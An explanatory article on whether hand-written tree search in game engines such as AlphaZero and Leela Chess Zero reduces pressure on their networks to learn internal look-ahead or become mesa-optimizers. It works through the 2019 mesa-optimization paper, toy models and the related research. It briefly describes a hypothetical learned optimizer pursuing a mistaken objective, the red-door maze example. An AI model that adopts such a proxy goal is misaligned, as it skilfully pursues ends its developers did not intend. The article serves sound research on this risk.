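# Did built-in tree search keep game-playing networks from learning to look ahead?

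## How do a network and a tree search work together in a game engine?

Game engines are programs that choose moves in games such as chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). One successful design combines a neural network with a tree search. The network estimates from a single position which moves are promising and who is likely to win, and the search uses those estimates to explore what could happen next. Programmers write the search by hand, while the network learns from millions of games.

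The AI safety paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) suggested that, with this division of labour, the hand-written search might take away some of the pressure on the network to learn a search of its own. Researchers have since looked inside such networks, especially the one in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, and found internal values that represent future moves. Whether this counts against the 2019 suggestion depends on what each part of the engine does, and on how a few terms that people often use interchangeably are defined.

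The design became well known through AlphaZero, a DeepMind system. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe how it started from random play, knowing only the rules, and learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It then played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, the 2016 computer-chess champion, and lost none. DeepMind's next system, MuZero, runs much the same search but uses a learned model of the game instead of the rules (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, follows AlphaZero's method. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) call it the strongest neural chess engine available. Its developers publish the networks, so outsiders can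 study how they work.

### What the network takes in and puts out

AlphaZero and Leela each use one network with a shared body and two sets of final layers, called the policy head and the value head, so a single forward pass (one run from input to output) yields both results. People also call these heads the policy network and the value network.

The network takes the position as input. For chess, AlphaZero's network receives 119 grids of 8×8 squares. They mark where each side's pieces are now and where they were in the previous seven positions, and they record facts the board doesn't show, such as castling rights. Leela's input is similar. Its network is a transformer, the type used in modern language models, and it processes each of the 64 squares roughly as a language model processes a word.

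The policy head gives every legal move a probability. AlphaZero's version has a slot for each of 4,672 conceivable chess moves; the engine sets the illegal ones to zero and rescales the rest so they sum to one. The value head predicts the result. AlphaZero's prediction is one number, the expected outcome on a scale from −1 (a loss for the player to move) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win). Leela's value head gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and the search subtracts the loss probability from the win probability to get a number on the same scale.

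Neither of the network's outputs contains a plan. If the policy head gives a knight move a probability of 0.6, the network could have calculated several moves ahead, or the move could resemble knight moves that turned out well in training. The probability would look the same either way, so researchers who want to know what the network computes have to study its internal values.

### One simulation, step by step

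All three engines use Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS. The search grows a tree whose root is the current position. Each branch is a move and leads to the position that move produces. For every move $a$ from a position, the search stores the policy probability $P_a$, the number of visits $N_a$, and the average value $Q_a$ of the positions it has evaluated below that move.

One round of the search, called a simulation, has four steps:

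1. Select. From the root, the search follows the highest-scoring move at each position until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expand. It adds that position to the tree.
3. Evaluate. The network runs once on the new position and returns move probabilities and a value. If the game is over there, AlphaZero and Leela use the actual result instead of the network's guess.
4. Back up. The search carries the value back along the path to the root. Each move on the path gains one visit, and the search folds the value into that move's average. The sign flips at every turn, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

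Selection is the step with the formula in it. Leaving aside small differences between engines, the score of a move is

$$\text{score}_a = Q_a + \frac{c \, P_a \sqrt{T}}{1 + N_a}$$

where $T$ is the total number of visits to all the moves from that position.

The first term is the move's average value so far. The second is an exploration bonus. It is proportional to the policy probability, so the search looks early at moves the network rates highly. The bonus shrinks as the move collects visits, because $N_a$ is in the denominator, and grows when the search visits other moves, because each of those visits increases $T$. The factor $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. In MuZero it starts at 1.25 and grows so slowly that 800 visits add only about 0.04.

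In this example, a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, to which the policy head gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The constant $c$ is 1.25, and a move without visits has an average of 0, as in MuZero (Leela uses a different starting estimate). The formula would give every move a bonus of zero before the first visit, because $T$ is then zero, so the example counts the evaluation of the root position as one visit. The network's values are invented, and the table shows them from the point of view of the player choosing between A, B and C.

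| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move followed | Value passed back | Move's record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.13 | A | −0.2 | A: 1 visit, average −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.18 | B | +0.4 | B: 1 visit, average +0.40 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.22 | B | +0.1 | B: 2 visits, average +0.25 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.25 | A | −0.4 | A: 2 visits, average −0.30 |
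| 5 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.28 | B | +0.4 | B: 3 visits, average +0.30 |

In the first simulation, only the policy probabilities matter, so the search follows A. The position after A gets a slightly bad value, −0.2, which makes A's score −0.2 + 1.25 × 0.6 × √2 / 2, or about 0.33. B, still unvisited, scores 1.25 × 0.3 × √2, or about 0.53. The second simulation therefore follows B, and because the position after B gets a good value, the third does too.

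This time the position after B is already in the tree, so the search goes one move deeper, picks a reply for the opponent by the same formula, and evaluates the position after that reply. The value is only +0.1, which lowers B's average from 0.40 to 0.25. A now scores 0.55 in the formula and B scores 0.50, so the fourth simulation goes back to A. The second visit to A gives a worse result, and the fifth simulation returns to B.

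After five simulations, A has two visits, B has three and C has none. As shares, that is 0.4, 0.6 and 0, compared with the policy's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so B has replaced A, the network's first choice, as the top move. A longer search will eventually visit C, because its bonus keeps growing until it gets a visit. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move of its training games.

When the search stops, the engine plays the most visited move if it is in a match. In training games, AlphaZero picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, and it trains the policy head to match the same visit counts.

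This search averages evaluations in the backup step, whereas traditional chess programs assume best play by both sides and pass the value of the single best line up the tree. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging over many positions tends to cancel the stray errors in a neural network's evaluations, while a traditional search carries the largest errors to the root. The network also makes the search far more selective. AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand chess positions per second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish.

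An engine can also play without the tree search, by running one forward pass and choosing the move with the highest policy probability. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's policy network without the search because they wanted to find algorithms that had emerged inside the network, rather than the tree search its programmers had added.

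### Four things that are easy to confuse

Everything in the worked example is built-in search, meaning programmers wrote it, it runs outside the network, and anyone can confirm it exists by reading the code. We can't infer from it what happens inside the network. An engine whose network judged positions purely by surface patterns would still look many moves ahead, because the tree search would explore those moves.

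Learned look-ahead is a computation inside a single forward pass that represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues contrast it with heuristics about the current board. A knight fork, which attacks two pieces at once, is often a good move, and a network could learn to favour forks from their geometry alone. By contrast, in one puzzle from their study, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A network with look-ahead would represent the rook move internally while computing the probability of the knight move, and disturbing that representation would change the probability.

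Information about the rook move could be present in the network without affecting its output, so both halves of the definition matter. Look-ahead can also affect the output without determining it. Sandmann and colleagues found puzzles in which Leela's look-ahead works normally on the correct line, but the network still rates another move higher. Finding look-ahead in one position also doesn't show that it happens in all of them. Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose difficult tactical puzzles, and they do not claim that Leela's network looks ahead in every position.

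Learned search also requires the network to compare several lines of play. In the knight example, it would have to follow at least one other first move to its consequences and choose between the moves based on how the two lines turned out. A network that represents only the winning line might have found it by recognising a familiar pattern of sacrifice and mate, without considering alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that Leela's network handles multiple possible sequences. That is closer to search, though a network could represent two lines without using their results to choose between them.

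The fourth term, mesa-optimizer, comes from Hubinger and colleagues. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. Training is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches for network weights that do well on the training objective. If training produces a model that is also an optimizer, that model is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is Greek for "below"). MCTS also fits the definition of an optimizer, but programmers built it into the engine, so it does not make the network a mesa-optimizer.

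The definition of an optimizer concerns internal structure, so a system doesn't meet it just by getting good results. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably without running any search; its designer did the searching. Likewise, a network could play strong chess from a single forward pass without containing an optimizer.

A network that has learned to search may still lack an objective. It could compare two lines using rules that differ from one kind of position to the next, without any general standard of success. The safety worry is about that standard. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that trains only in mazes with red doors and may learn to head for red objects instead of doors. In a maze with blue doors, it would then go skilfully to the wrong place. They assume that search gives a system enough structure for a coherent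 objective, but admit in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

The four terms also do not form a strict hierarchy. A network that scored each legal move in the current position against an internal objective and picked the best would meet the 2019 definition without representing any later moves. In chess, though, the interesting cases involve looking ahead.

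### The dispute over "optimizer"

Some researchers doubt that the 2019 definition can distinguish real networks that search from those that don't. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from a training programme for AI safety researchers, points out that a transformer's attention layers could count as search. An attention layer sets how much weight each part of the input gets, and so narrows many options down to a few by some criterion. If that is enough, nearly every transformer qualifies. But if the definition requires a procedure like MCTS that can repeat for as long as necessary, a transformer's forward pass cannot qualify, because it has a fixed number of layers.

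The essay itself argues that mesa-optimization comes in degrees. It compares a network to a grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time to work through a tree and relies on heuristics shaped by years of doing so. The essay predicts that networks will similarly use a messy stack of shortcuts that includes fragments of search. This is partly because space is limited. A feed-forward network cannot call the same routine repeatedly, so it would need a new copy of the search step in layer after layer. A network with room for only a few such steps would probably do better with heuristics.

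One reader replied to the essay that networks can carry many computations at once and might well have room for the copies, particularly for a general search process that helps with many tasks. The replies also included experiments in which transformers seem to refine an estimate step by step across their layers, as an iterative algorithm would. The essay's author conceded that they would change their mind if a network solved small packing problems by the standard step-by-step algorithm.

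For a chess network, the choice of definition can determine the answer before any experiment starts. A researcher can test for look-ahead or the comparison of lines by changing a value inside the network and seeing how that affects the move. An explicitly represented objective is much harder to test for, because nobody has specified what one would look like inside a transformer.

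## What did the 2019 theory predict about built-in search?

Hubinger and colleagues make their suggestion about built-in search in one short paragraph, at the end of a long discussion of what makes mesa-optimizers more or less likely. The suggestion depends on an argument from a few pages earlier about whether a system works out good actions during training or each time the trained network runs.

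### Training can do the work, or the network can

Hubinger and colleagues start by assuming that any given level of performance takes some minimum amount of optimization. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the remaining options, so choosing one move out of 32 takes five bits.

It's less obvious how to count the bits that training supplies. In the comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the 2019 blog version of this part of the paper, a reader asked how many times gradient descent, the usual training method, halves anything. Another comment suggested comparing all possible settings of the network's weights with the settings that do at least as well as the trained network:

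$$\text{bits} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible settings}}{\text{number of settings with an error at least as low}}$$

If one in a thousand random settings of the weights would do as well as the trained network, training has supplied about ten bits of information. The formula is inexact because weights vary continuously, so the settings can't be counted.

Optimization can happen during training, which tunes the network until its immediate response to a position is good. It can also happen when the trained network runs, if the network itself compares options, which would make it a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues thought that optimizing during training was better for many systems of the time, because developers used far more computing power to train a model than to run it. The result would be a network of finely tuned heuristics. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a few simple rules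 give perfect play, so search cannot improve on them.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that this approach does not scale to chess, Go and shogi. The best programs for those games used a tree search, which does fresh optimization for every position. They then consider a DQN (deep Q-network) agent, which estimates how much reward each available action will bring and takes the one with the highest estimate, without a built-in search. They write that if developers could train such an agent to play chess well, it "plausibly would have to learn to internally perform something like a tree search". A footnote adds that this assumes reasonable limits on the agent's computation. Without such limits, the agent could store the best move for every position and never need to search.

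According to the 2019 theory, search suits games like chess for two reasons. First, the games branch so much that most positions are new. Heuristics have to work in whatever position comes up, whereas a search only has to find the best move in the current one. Second, training tends to favour simpler solutions, other things being equal, and a search procedure is much shorter than a list of good responses to a vast number of positions. Chess has an enormous number of positions, but tree search guided by heuristics works well in all of them.

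Hubinger and colleagues also list reasons a network might not learn to search. Search takes time to run, so any pressure towards fast networks favours heuristics worked out during training. Training also improves a network in small steps, so it may never arrive at a search algorithm if a partial one is useless. They therefore argue that games like chess favour learned search, though perhaps not strongly enough to produce it.

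### What the paragraph claims

Under the heading "Hard-coded optimization", Hubinger and colleagues propose a way to reduce the incentive for a network to learn its own optimization. Programmers would write the search, and the network would supply only the objective used to evaluate outcomes. They reason that the more optimization the built-in search does, the less the network needs to do. Their example is Monte Carlo tree search, which "might decrease the benefit of mesa-optimizers".

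Hubinger and colleagues make this claim cautiously. They call built-in search a "possible means" of alleviating "some" of the issues, and they offer no experiment or estimate of the effect's size. They also limit the claim to built-in search that is relevant to the task. They say that the benefit of a mesa-optimizer might fall, not that fewer will appear. Training could still produce learned search if it improves the network's results enough to outweigh its drawbacks.

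AlphaZero only partly matches the design in the paragraph. Its value head supplies something like an objective, since it scores the positions that the search reaches. But its policy head guides which moves the search tries first, and choosing where to look is part of searching. A network that could predict the search's results would guide it better. The paragraph's reasoning therefore fits the value head better than the policy head, and Jenner and colleagues later studied the policy head in Leela.

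The proposal also addresses only whether a mesa-optimizer arises, so it would not improve the objective of one that arose anyway. The paper's second claim is that built-in search lets developers train the objective directly, but this refers to the built-in search's objective, not the mesa-optimizer's.

### Does the toy model give this result?

Hubinger and colleagues support the first half of their argument, that there is pressure towards learned search, with a small mathematical model. In the model, an environment has $N$ different situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has $P$ bits of optimization in total. Some of these bits can go towards giving the network the ability to search, and $f(x)$ is the number of bits needed to produce a network that does $x$ bits of optimization itself each time it runs.

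The remaining $P - f(x)$ bits go into tuning the network's ready-made responses. Since the situations have nothing in common, training has to divide these bits among all $N$ of them. The network's own search doesn't have this problem, because it can put all $x$ bits into whichever situation it faces. The total for each situation is therefore

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

and the model assumes that training ends up with the $x$ that makes this total largest. As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks towards zero while the second stays the same, so learned search becomes more attractive in more diverse environments.

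The paper gives no numbers, so these are invented. Let $P$ be 10,000, let $N$ be 100, and let $f(x)$ be $x^2$, so that doubling the network's search takes four times as many bits of training. A network that does no search gets 10,000 / 100 = 100 bits per situation. At $x = 50$, training uses 2,500 bits on the ability to search, which leaves 7,500 for tuning, or 75 per situation. The network's own search adds 50 bits, for a total of 125, which is the maximum. At $x = 60$, the total falls to 124.

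The formula has no term for built-in search, so predicting its effect requires an extra assumption about how built-in and learned search combine. The simplest assumption is that built-in search adds 30 bits to the total for every value of $x$, which leaves the best value of $x$ at 50. Under this assumption, built-in search makes the engine stronger without changing how much search the network learns.

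The outcome is different if the built-in search duplicates the network's work. Suppose the first 30 bits of the network's search would only find what the tree search finds anyway. The last term of the formula is then the larger of $x$ and 30. A network with $x = 50$ still reaches 125, but a network with $x = 0$ gets the full 100 bits of tuning plus 30 from the tree search, a total of 130, so the best choice for training is a network that doesn't search at all.

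| Effect of the built-in search | Last term of the formula | Best $x$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No built-in search | $x$ | 50 | 125 |
| Adds 30 separate bits | $x + 30$ | 50 | 155 |
| Duplicates the first 20 bits of the network's search | larger of $x$ and 20 | 50 | 125 |
| Duplicates the first 30 bits of the network's search | larger of $x$ and 30 | 0 | 130 |
| Makes each bit of the network's search worth 20% more | $1.2x$ | 60 | 136 |

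The prediction therefore holds only if the two kinds of search are substitutes, meaning that more of one makes the other less valuable. If they are independent, built-in search doesn't affect what the network learns, and if they are complements, as in the last row, the network learns to search more.

Even when built-in search and the network's own search are substitutes, the model doesn't produce the gradual trade-off that the paragraph describes. Built-in search that duplicates 20 bits leaves the best $x$ at 50, because a network without its own search would reach only 120. With these numbers, the best $x$ drops abruptly from 50 to 0 at 25 bits.

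A gradual decline does appear if the engine only has to be good enough, for example if it needs 120 bits and gains nothing from more. Without built-in search, the network must then supply at least about 28 bits. With a separate built-in search worth 10 bits, it must supply about 11, and with one worth 30, it doesn't need to search at all. The paragraph may be describing this case, since it refers to how much optimization the network "needs" to do. But training usually keeps adjusting the weights as long as the results improve, rather than stopping at a target, which is closer to the maximizing version.

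In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger described how the substitution could fail. He said that mesa-optimization might also be happening inside the AlphaZero and MuZero networks, and that this could occur if the built-in search was not the kind of search the task required. For example, a tree search with a few hundred simulations could miss a long forced win that the network could find.

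### Weak points in the model

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and readers of the blog version questioned two of them.

One of the theory's assumptions is that every situation needs a completely distinct policy. A reader pointed to GPT-2, a language model that does well at many tasks by using the same learned skill of prediction. When tasks overlap like this, adding more of them makes training more worthwhile, which is the opposite of what the theory implies. Chess positions overlap too, since the same forks and pins turn up in many games. In the formula, overlap works like a smaller $N$. If the 100 situations in the example amounted to only 20 distinct ones, the best $x$ would fall from 50 to 10, leaving much less learned search for a tree search to displace.

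The other assumption is that the difficulty of learning search, $f(x)$, doesn't depend on the environment, because search is a general procedure that looks the same everywhere. A reader called this blatantly false, because good search algorithms exploit the structure of their problem. For example, finding the longest path through a network of points is hard in general, but easy if the connections run one way and never form a loop. A neural network would have to learn that kind of structure for each domain. One of the paper's authors accepted that the difficulty would vary somewhat, and the footnote now says only that it should be "relatively independent" of the environment. The author still thought that environments differ mainly in how much search they require, while the reader thought they differ mainly in how hard search is to learn.

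The model also leaves out the computing power that search uses. A footnote mentions that limited computing power puts a ceiling on $x$, but below this ceiling the model includes no penalty for searching more.

### Would the network search without it?

Built-in search can suppress learned search only if the network would otherwise have learned it. Commenters on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* disagreed about this, starting with the remark about the DQN agent.

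A critic argued that a network with enough capacity and training, say using all the computing resources in the world, could play chess well with a very large bundle of heuristics. The critic also expected AlphaZero's network to play very well without its tree search, and to keep improving as it got larger.

One of the paper's authors replied that they believed AlphaZero without tree search was about as strong as an International Master, the title below grandmaster. They wrote that it was unclear how much search the policy network did internally, but they suspected that it already did some and that it would have to do more to match the full AlphaZero. This exchange led to the footnote about reasonable computational constraints. So this author did not expect built-in search to remove learned search completely, even in the paper's main example.

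The critic then made the stronger claim that heuristics alone are enough for *any* level of play, even if adding a built-in search would always make the player better. The critic suspected that if AlphaZero's network did contain something like a tree search, a larger network with the same training would not. In the paper, by contrast, Hubinger and colleagues expect larger networks to be more likely to become mesa-optimizers, because they can represent a wider range of algorithms. Researchers could test this disagreement by looking for learned search in networks of different sizes.

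Another comment offered a game as a counterexample to the stronger claim. Two players start with an empty string. On each turn, a player adds "A" or "B" to the end, and the game replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a standard function that turns any text into 256 random-looking bits. After ten turns, the first player wins if the first bit is 1.

Changing one letter scrambles the whole hash, so there is no known rule of thumb for judging who is ahead from the current string, and a player has to work through the continuations. A computer can do this almost instantly because there are only 1,024 ways for the game to end. A network could also memorise the answers, because the game always starts from the same empty string and has just 2,046 later positions. The same comment suggests a one-player version with a random starting string, which is a better test because there are too many starting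 points to memorise.

The critic agreed that heuristics would fail at the hash game and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, a term they admitted they could not yet define. Later in the thread they became less sure that heuristics would fail at the game, and thought a network might achieve some accuracy in the one-player version.

Chess falls somewhere between tic-tac-toe and the hash game. In most positions, heuristics can use visible clues to judge which side is better and which moves are worth considering. But in some positions the outcome depends on one exact sequence of moves, and a similar-looking position with a pawn on a different square has a different answer. If learned search helps anywhere in chess, it should help in those positions.

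*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an essay from August 2022, argues that networks may not learn to search even when search would be the simplest solution. The argument that compression favors search is based on the length of a program and leaves out how long it takes to run. A forward pass has limited room for computation, and comparing candidates leaves less of it for heuristics. The essay makes an exception for tasks such as randomly generated mazes, which have few regularities for heuristics to exploit. In the comments, its author expected that AlphaZero's policy network does not search, but was unsure what to make of a network "literally trained to imitate the outcome of a search", and thought it might fail in unfamiliar situations in the same way as a real search.

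On AXRP, Hubinger was more optimistic about what a network can do in one pass. He said even a simple layered network could probably carry out a basic search, with some layers producing possibilities and later layers refining them. He did not know how easily training would produce such a search, and guessed that most systems at the time did not contain one.

This makes it hard to interpret a failure to find search in AlphaZero's network. Hubinger and colleagues could say that the tree search had made learned search unnecessary. The 2022 essay would explain the failure by the limited space in a forward pass, and would predict the same result for a network that had never trained with a tree search. Researchers would have to look at such a network to find out which explanation is right.

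### A strong reading and a weak reading

The 2019 suggestion has two possible readings. On the strong reading, a network that trains with built-in search learns no look-ahead, which in the toy model means that the best $x$ falls to 0. On the weak reading, the network learns less look-ahead than it would have learned without it, which means only that the best $x$ falls below 50.

The paper's wording fits the weak reading. Hubinger and colleagues write that built-in search might *decrease* the benefit of mesa-optimizers, and that the network's own optimization can be "less strong". The strong reading is still worth considering because it's tempting to think a network has no reason to learn to plan when there is already a planner around it. It's also the version that would matter most for safety, since a designer who could rely on it would know that all the search was in code that people can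 read.

The strong reading is also much easier to test. Researchers can refute it by showing that a single network represents a future move and that its choice of the present move depends on that representation. Confirming the strong reading would be far harder, because researchers who find no look-ahead may have used a method that misses it or chosen positions that don't require it.

Researchers can't settle the weak reading by studying a single network, no matter how much look-ahead they find in it. If they could measure $x$ and found that it was 50, the built-in search might have had no effect, or it might have brought $x$ down from 80. They need a second network that trained without the built-in search, or with less of it, and is otherwise as similar as possible. They also need a way to measure the amount of look-ahead, such as how many moves ahead it reaches, how many positions it occurs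 in, or how strongly it affects the chosen move, though these measures could give conflicting results.

A fair comparison is hard to build for a system like AlphaZero. The tree search chooses the moves in the training games and provides the targets for the policy head, so removing it also changes the positions the network sees and what it learns to predict. Varying the number of simulations is a milder change, but a longer search usually gives better targets and so a stronger network, which might look further ahead simply because it is better at chess. Researchers could compare networks of equal strength instead, but the weaker method would need more training or a larger network to catch up, and either could affect look-ahead too.

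Both readings are about look-ahead, but the paragraph is about mesa-optimizers, which must also compare options and represent an objective. Evidence of look-ahead alone would refute the strong reading as stated here, but it would not settle whether the network is an optimizer in the sense that worried Hubinger and colleagues.

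## What does a network learn when it is trained to match a tree search?

AlphaZero's network is trained partly to predict the result of its own tree search. In a single forward pass, the policy head has to predict how hundreds of simulations will divide their visits among the legal moves. Training compares the network's outputs with their targets before any search can correct them. This counts against the 2019 suggestion's assumption that a network has less to do when a tree search works alongside it.

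### The training loop

For each position in its games against itself, AlphaZero recorded the share of search visits that each move received, written $\pi_a$ for move $a$. When the game ended, it added the result $z$, which is +1, 0 or −1 for the player whose turn it was. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 processors to generate games and 64 to train the networks, so most of the hardware produced search results for the networks to learn from. Training on chess took nine hours, 44 million games and 700,000 small updates to the weights. Each update used 4,096 positions, and new games always used the latest weights.

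Each update changes the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is:

$$\text{loss} = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + k \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

Here $v$ is the value head's prediction, $p_a$ is the policy head's probability for move $a$, $\theta$ stands for all the weights, and $k$ is a small constant.

The first term is the value error. If the network predicts 0.2 and the player wins, the error is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. Similar positions can lead to different results, so the prediction with the lowest average error is the average result.

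The tree search chose the moves for both sides, so that average describes games between two players who search. Suppose a position is winning only for a player who finds a difficult combination, and the search usually finds it. The target will then usually be +1, and a value head that misses the combination will have a large error. The target is noisy, however, because training moves are chosen with some randomness, and one weak move late in a game can change the result attached to every earlier position.

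The second term is the cross-entropy between the visit shares and the policy. It is lowest when the policy gives every move exactly its share of the visits. The third term penalises large weights, a standard way to stop a network from fitting noise in its training data. It doesn't depend on the position, and it doesn't directly push the network towards either heuristics or search.

### A sacrifice that the search finds

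In this invented position, White has three legal moves, one of which is a winning sacrifice. The network gives the sacrifice a probability of only 5%, but the search finds the win and makes 90% of its visits to that move.

The policy head computes a raw score for each move, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to a move's logit is $p_a - \pi_a$, so for the sacrifice it is 0.05 − 0.90 = −0.85. Training moves each logit against its gradient, which raises the sacrifice's logit and lowers those of the other two moves.

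| Move | Network's probability | Share of visits | Gradient on the logit | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | 0.05 | 0.90 | −0.85 | 0.18 |
| Quiet move | 0.80 | 0.08 | +0.72 | 0.61 |
| Third move | 0.15 | 0.02 | +0.13 | 0.21 |

The last column assumes a step of size 1 applied directly to the logits. Real training changes the weights that produce the logits, and the network uses the same weights for every other position. An update that makes this sacrifice more likely may also make unsound sacrifices more likely in other positions, unless the network can tell the positions apart.

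The network could predict the share of visits the search gave each move by looking ahead or by recognising a familiar pattern. The loss compares the network's probabilities only with those shares, not with the lines the search examined, so both methods reduce it equally if they produce the same probabilities.

### Does the tree search take the pressure off?

The policy loss from missing the sacrifice is the same however easily the search makes up for the mistake. In the terms of the 2019 toy model, this loss measures the network alone, so the search's bits don't count towards it. The intuition behind the 2019 suggestion comes from match play, where the mistake does no harm because the search would find the sacrifice and the engine would play it anyway.

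The argument works better for programs that measure the error after the search. Silver and colleagues describe one called KnightCap, which combined a traditional search with a training method called TD(leaf). This method followed the search's best line to the end and adjusted the evaluation of the position there. KnightCap could badly misjudge the position on the board without harming its results, as long as the search looked past it. Stockfish's programmers divided the work between search and evaluation in a similar way, but by hand. The 2016 version's evaluation formula is considered accurate only in quiet positions, so an extra search first resolves any pending captures. These designs resemble the 2019 proposal, in which the network supplies only a way to evaluate outcomes.

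AlphaZero's value head is more like its policy head. Training compares the value head's prediction for each position directly with the game result, including positions in the middle of an exchange of pieces.

The search can still influence the network indirectly. In AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for Go, a new version had to win more than 55% of its games against the previous best before it could generate the training games. Both versions played with search, so a network whose mistakes the search could correct might still pass. AlphaZero dropped this test, but developers still care mainly about the strength of the whole engine. A larger network takes longer to evaluate each position, so they may choose a smaller one and rely on search to compensate. The smaller network then has less capacity to learn look-ahead.

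### Expert iteration

Expert iteration trains a network to imitate a search that the network itself improves. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed it independently of AlphaGo Zero in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. The search, which they call the expert, finds strong moves in particular positions, and the network, which they call the apprentice, learns to generalise them to new positions. The improved network then guides the next search, making it stronger too.

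Anthony and colleagues compare the apprentice to human intuition and the expert to slow, deliberate reasoning. They describe networks in standard reinforcement learning as choosing moves "with no lookahead". That accurately describes the code, but they did not examine what happened inside the network.

The method was tested on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with a chain of stones. The first expert was a tree search with no neural network. It ran 10,000 simulations per move and evaluated positions by playing random moves to the end of the game.

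After the apprentice had trained on 100,000 positions, its first choice differed from the expert's move about 47% of the time. Anthony and colleagues then added 300,000 positions from games the apprentice played. Using a single forward pass per move, the resulting network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. The two were about equal, and the margin is too small to show that the network was stronger.

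The network may play as well as the expert without having learned to search. The expert evaluates positions with random playouts, which are noisy, so its errors vary from position to position. A network trained on hundreds of thousands of positions can average out much of this noise. This explanation is simpler than learned search, but we can't tell from the network's strength alone which is right.

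When the network then guided the same search, the combination won 97% of games against the plain search, whereas the plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. The gain is so large because the network gives the search a starting judgement at every position in the tree, which the plain search would need thousands of simulations to reach. The next apprentice therefore has a much better player to imitate, and in later experiments the apprentices comfortably beat experts from earlier in training.

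### How far the target moves from the network's own opinion

The search starts from the network's probabilities, so its visit counts partly reflect what the network already believed. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out how the two combine. They show that the visit shares approximate the policy $y$ that maximises

$$\sum_a q_a y_a - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(p, y)$$

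where $q_a$ is the value that the search found for move $a$. The first term is the average value of the moves that $y$ picks. The second is a penalty for moving away from the network's probabilities $p$, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The solution is

$$y_a = \frac{\lambda \, p_a}{\alpha - q_a}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{A + N}$$

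where $c$ is the exploration constant from the search formula, $N$ is the number of simulations, $A$ is the number of legal moves, and $\alpha$ is whatever number makes the shares add up to one. In a long search, $\lambda$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the target depends more on the values and less on the network's first opinion.

The next table applies this solution to a sacrifice that the network rates at 5%, assuming 30 legal moves, $c = 1.25$, and equal values for all the other moves.

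| Advantage of the sacrifice in value | Target after 50 simulations | After 800 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 61% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 74% | 90% | 97% |

The 90% in the earlier example is therefore what 800 simulations would give for an advantage of about 0.4. A smaller advantage produces a weaker target, but repeated rounds of search and training can make up for this. If the network learned the 19% target exactly and the values stayed the same, the next search of 50 simulations would give the sacrifice 41%, and the one after that 62%. The result of one search doesn't limit what the network eventually has to match.

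Training can also reinforce the network's tendency to overlook a good move. If the search never visits the sacrifice, the target for that move is 0 and the gradient is +0.05, so training lowers the move's probability further. Grill and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of visit counts in short searches, along with the fact that it can take many extra simulations before the counts reflect a newly found promising move. AlphaZero reduces the risk by adding random noise to the probabilities at the root.

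Grill and colleagues propose using the exact solution instead of the visit counts to choose moves and train the network. Their version outperformed the original algorithm on Atari games and simulated control tasks, especially with few simulations. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) builds on this and computes the solution with Newton's method, a fast way to solve equations numerically. A more accurate target should increase the pressure on the network to anticipate the search, because it contains more information about the values the search found.

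Sandmann and colleagues see a similar process in language models that learn to reason. The model writes several chains of thought for a problem, and training makes the steps of the successful ones more likely. But sampling produces a solution only as often as the model already tends to produce it. A tree search can visit an unlikely move more and more often once its value looks good, so it can correct a network that gives another move a much higher probability.

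### Why recognising patterns might be enough

The limited computation in a forward pass also favours learning patterns over look-ahead here. A search of 800 simulations runs the network about 800 times. For a 15-layer network like the one in the Leela studies, that is about 12,000 layers of computation, compared with 15 in a single pass. Many simulations explore separate branches, so they don't form one long chain, but a single pass still can't reproduce them all. Some error will remain, and training will reduce it wherever that is easiest. A pattern that improves predictions in thousands of ordinary positions may reduce the error more than look-ahead that works in a few sharp ones.

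A network trained to imitate tree search can also end up much weaker than the search. Anthony and colleagues report that this happened in an earlier attempt on Atari games, even with 800,000 example moves.

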